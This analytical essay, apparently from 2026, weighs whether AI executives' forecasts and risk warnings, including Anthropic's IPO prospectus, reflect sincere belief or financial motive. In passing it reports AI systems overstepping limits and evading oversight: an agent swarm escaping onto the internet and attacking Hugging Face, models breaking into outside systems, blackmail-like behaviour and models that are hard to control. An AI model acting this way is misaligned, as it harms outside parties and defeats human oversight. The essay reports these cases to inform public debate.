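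His rule also leaves open how the error grows for more distant forecasts. If leaders are at most a year early, something they expect in five years will arrive within six. If it takes six, investors who require 10% a year would pay about 9% less for the resulting profits than if it took five. If everything can take three times as long as leaders say, the wait could be 15 years, and the profits would be worth 61% less today. The results so far do not show which possibility is right, and most of a company's valuation may depend on it.

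AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a much harsher verdict. By August 2026 the site had settled five of the 12 prominent forecasts it was tracking, and only one had come true. Three of the four misses were by company leaders: Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk. The verdict is harsher partly because the site grades each settled forecast as either a hit or a miss, so a forecast that is six months too early counts the same as one that is completely wrong. Altman had also hedged, writing only that AI agents "may" join the workforce in 2025.

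Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In October he said this was already true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with, a limit he had not mentioned in March. He was right about the direction but too early about the date, and he defended the forecast by narrowing it. Schrand and Zechman's work on fraud is a reason to watch for this habit, although the narrowing was neither illegal nor hidden.

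Musk's forecast fits the financial explanation better. In April 2024 he said that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human the following year, or within two years. He was talking to Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, a major investor. Seven weeks later, Musk's AI company announced a $6 billion funding round. Musk gave up nothing by making the claim, and AI Forecast Ledger has marked it as a miss. But he has also spent about a decade announcing self-driving cars too early, so he may make forecasts like this whether or not he needs money.

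### Google DeepMind on AI that helps build AI

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The lab's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

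*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He said this in an interview published on November 29.

Both statements can be true. If AI tools let researchers do 30% more work, but each further improvement takes 30% more work to find, progress continues at its old speed when it would have slowed without the tools. The lab may also have learned something new in the weeks between the two statements.

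The livelier account went to a general audience and the more cautious one appeared in a written report, as one would expect if leaders oversell in interviews. This is very weak evidence of that, since Google has plenty of its own money and no funding round to promote. Google also sells computing capacity, so crediting computing power suits its business.

Anthropic made its bolder claim in its registration statement, where the legal risk is greater. By Mowshowitz's reading, the company makes "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, the core of its business plan there and tells investors that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. Its leaders probably believe this, because the company would be liable for even an honest mistake in the statement.

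### Amodei's essays and Anthropic's prospectus

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei asks readers to imagine a "country" of 50 million AI systems, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He writes that it would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. He describes several ways a model might come to want humanity dead, such as by deciding that it was playing a video game and had to defeat the other players. He also rejects the idea that disaster is inevitable and says humanity's odds are good if people act carefully.

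By September, Amodei wanted the industry to slow down. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI capabilities were improving too fast for safety work to keep up. He was responding partly to an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's internal agents got onto the internet without permission and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) reports Amodei's warning that a more capable version of that swarm could seize computers across the internet.

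Anthropic published its registration statement six weeks later.

| Subject | Amodei | Anthropic's registration statement |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | A probability of 10–25% | Advanced AI systems pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without enough safeguards |
| AI acting alone | A swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months | AI could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" |
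| AI building AI | One generation may build the next without human help in as little as one or two years | Anthropic might not notice a major acceleration until afterward |
| Safety falling behind | The industry must slow down | More safety incidents, regulation or harm to its reputation could hurt the business |

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes Amodei's 10–25% figure as the probability that AI destroys humanity. But Amodei gave that range in 2023 as the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization, which includes disasters that people survive.

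Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger "quite a lot" and mentions existential risk only in the passive voice. The sentence that most news reports quoted is in the active voice, but he has a point, because it doesn't make clear who would be responsible. Its subject is advanced AI systems in general, not Claude, and its warning about what could happen if such systems "were misused" leaves out who would misuse them.

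Other readers thought the filing was startlingly frank. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called its risk factors the wildest in the history of public offerings. The risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. In it, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests, and that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail. It also warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Both readings are fair, since Mills was comparing the filing with other companies' filings and Mowshowitz was comparing it with what people at Anthropic say elsewhere.

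The law would produce much of this wording even if everyone at Anthropic agreed with Amodei's essays. A prospectus tells investors how they could lose money, so it presents each danger as a cost to the business. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) criticizes the company for leaving out the harm its products could do to everyone else. Lawyers also avoid probabilities and dates that an investor could later attack as baseless. But leaving out catastrophe would also have been risky, because an investor could have cited Amodei's public estimate and accused the company of a half-truth.

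This explanation works less well for another of Mowshowitz's complaints, that Anthropic understated its willingness to pay real costs for safety. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic could have told investors openly that it will sacrifice profit for its mission. A wish to reassure buyers of the shares better explains why it didn't. Overall, the comparison is fairly good evidence that the law changes what leaders say in a prospectus, and weaker evidence that money does too.

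The timing of the September essay is harder to interpret. Anthropic had announced in June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement. According to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026), the company raised $81.3 billion in its offering on November 19. Amodei published his most alarming forecast about ten weeks before the offering, as the financial explanation would predict, but also soon after the attack on Hugging Face, as would be expected if he were responding to evidence. He also took a legal risk, because the law limits publicity before a public filing.

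Amodei kept discussing the subject once the offering was near or complete. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published that November, proposed principles for AI legislation. This is slightly better evidence of sincerity than silence would have been, but the founders must still wait months to sell the rest of their shares, so they still benefit from a high price.

### The case that warnings are advertising

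A leader who warns that a company's product is powerful is also making a claim that can help sell it. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei gave Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, as perhaps the best example of AI's power and risks. He wrote that it had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape." The essay appeared in the same month as the draft filing.

Warnings also set Anthropic apart from its competitors. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, describes AI's potential and enormous risk as in some ways the company's main selling point, since it courts business customers by emphasizing safety. The State of AI, a website on the industry, argues that discussing existential risk was for years "unusually cheap" for Anthropic and helped its brand, and that this changed only when the company had to repeat the warning under legal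 liability.

A call to slow down can benefit whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei made his proposal, Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to list its shares while boasting of a $30 trillion market. Altman and Musk both responded favorably, which is some evidence that the plan would not simply lock in Anthropic's lead. But rivals who are behind can gain from slowing the leader, and every developer could save money if they all agreed to compete less.

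Critics also accuse Anthropic of saying different things to the public and to legislators. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays claims that the company publicly supported strong oversight while opposing independent regulators, whistleblower protections and enforcement before harm occurs. If lobbying records confirmed this, they would be stronger evidence for the financial explanation than any comparison of essays, because a company's lobbying shows which rules it is willing to accept. Anthropic could still have honest objections to particular clauses.

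Some of the warnings may also be exaggerated. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports that some experts doubted that the swarm Amodei described was feasible. His forecast has a deadline, so people can check it in September 2027. His claim about Mythos Preview has held up better so far. The UK AI Security Institute reported that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small test network, though that network was weakly defended. This supports Amodei's accuracy but doesn't reveal his motive, since a true claim can still be advertising.

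The main weakness of the advertising explanation is that a company can show that its product is powerful without mentioning extinction, for example by publishing test results or letting customers try it. NVIDIA became one of the world's most valuable companies while its chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed talk of AI doom, so investors evidently don't need to hear such talk to pay a high price. Now that Anthropic is listed, researchers can measure how its share price responds to a warning.

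### The case that warnings are sincere and costly

Some leaders held these views before they had AI companies to promote. Altman wrote in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei co-wrote a paper on AI safety in 2016, years before he founded Anthropic. These statements are the most useful for judging sincerity because neither man yet owned shares in an AI developer whose price he could raise. Amodei's paper was about accidents with ordinary AI systems, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase, so it is evidence that he was concerned about safety early on, but it doesn't support his current estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

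That estimate has also been stable. Amodei gave a range of 10–25% in 2023 and said 25% in September 2025. Over roughly the same period, investors raised Anthropic's valuation from about $4 billion to $183 billion. If he were adjusting the estimate to suit investors, one might expect it to have changed more.

Anthropic told investors that its executives' warnings had attracted criticism from influential political figures. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the possible consequences the company named, including investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment over government contracts and employees' visas. Anthropic also said it expected to keep speaking out. A leader who didn't believe the warnings could have avoided some of this trouble by dropping them, and would have had reason to do so unless they helped the company more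 than they hurt it.

Anthropic has lost business over one of its positions. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, after it refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that the Pentagon then designated the company a national security risk. A district court sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. The refusal is what economists call a costly signal. It is evidence of what Anthropic's leaders think about surveillance and weapons, but little evidence of whether they expect AI to escape human control.

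Plaintiffs in two lawsuits have used AI leaders' public statements against their companies. On November 12, a week before Anthropic listed, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits want to block further work on the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices, and they cite company leaders' own statements that AI could threaten humanity. The Associated Press reported that AI chatbot subscribers had filed a different suit in September, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

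A lawsuit makes a speaker's earlier warnings credible only if the speaker foresaw it when giving them. Anthropic foresaw litigation by October, when, as Chakravorti notes, it warned investors that its statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation." Amodei's November essay is therefore better evidence of what he believes than his earlier ones. No court has ordered any of these companies to stop, and the expected cost of litigation may be small for a company worth more than $1 trillion.

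Whether warnings invite costly regulation depends on when a leader gives them. In May 2023 Altman asked senators to create an agency that would license powerful AI models. Congress was not close to passing such a law, so he risked little by asking. Two years later, when OpenAI had much more to lose from a delay, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. This change supports the financial explanation, though he may also have changed his mind after several releases passed without a disaster, or adapted to a government that disliked regulation.

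Anthropic has also committed to less than Amodei has proposed. It promised to take the first step of his three-part plan, giving outside evaluators access inside the company, whether or not other companies do the same. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that it will take the other steps only if the whole industry does. A sincere leader might well set that condition, because a company that slows down alone could lose its influence to less careful rivals, but so could an insincere leader who expects it never to be met. The condition is therefore little evidence of sincerity or insincerity until governments or competitors offer to meet it.

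Reece (2026), a blogger who puts the risk to humanity at zero and says he is tired of extreme rhetoric, still welcomed OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 over safety. If customers wanted the model and OpenAI could otherwise have sold it, the decision is better evidence that its leaders take danger seriously than their favorable response to Amodei's essay, because canceling a product costs more than inviting evaluators.

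### What employees believe

The available evidence suggests that the people who build the models are more worried in private than their leaders are in public, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the warnings were only marketing. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders believed the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back.

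Employees had voiced similar fears openly. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, one of his colleagues put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. Anthropic acknowledged in its registration statement that people at the company share the concern about existential risk.

This is some of the better evidence that the warnings are sincere, because employees who say a model is too dangerous to release are arguing against a sale that would benefit them as shareholders. But "many" could mean a small fraction of the staff, and people who fear AI may be more likely to take jobs at Anthropic or talk to reporters. A rumor about an astonishingly powerful secret model could also support a share price. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar, told the Associated Press in comments published by ABC News in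 November that people in the Silicon Valley "bubble" really think they are working for the good of humanity. They could be sincere and still be mistaken, because colleagues can reinforce one another's views.

The Axios report also creates a legal question for Anthropic. If its staff knew before the offering that internal models were hard to control, a shareholder might argue that the prospectus presented an existing problem as a mere possibility. Anthropic could reply that it had disclosed the break-ins that occurred during security tests and had warned that its models were getting better at evading oversight.

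### Skeptics and optimists with something to sell

People who dismiss the dangers often have money at stake too. In June 2025 Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI. NVIDIA sells chips to most of the industry, so Huang has a commercial reason to call AI safe. He also has a commercial reason to oppose the tighter limits on chip sales to China that Amodei has called for.

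Huang has also changed his emphasis under pressure. On November 5, 2025, the day of Friar's "backstop" remark, the *Financial Times* quoted him as saying that China would win the AI race. He had been complaining about regulation and energy costs in the West. NVIDIA soon issued a softer statement in which he said China was "nanoseconds behind America" and urged the US to win over developers worldwide. Both statements supported a policy that would help NVIDIA sell chips. This supports the financial explanation about as much as Friar's reversal does, although someone who honestly believed in wider chip sales would have argued the same way.

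In November 2025, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious research to frighten people into regulating open models out of existence. Meta had released several open models, which anyone can download. LeCun left soon afterward to start a company based on a different approach to AI. The company will attract more money if investors think today's language models are a dead end. But he had criticized those models for years while working for Meta, which spent billions on them, so his doubts probably came before his financial interest in being right.
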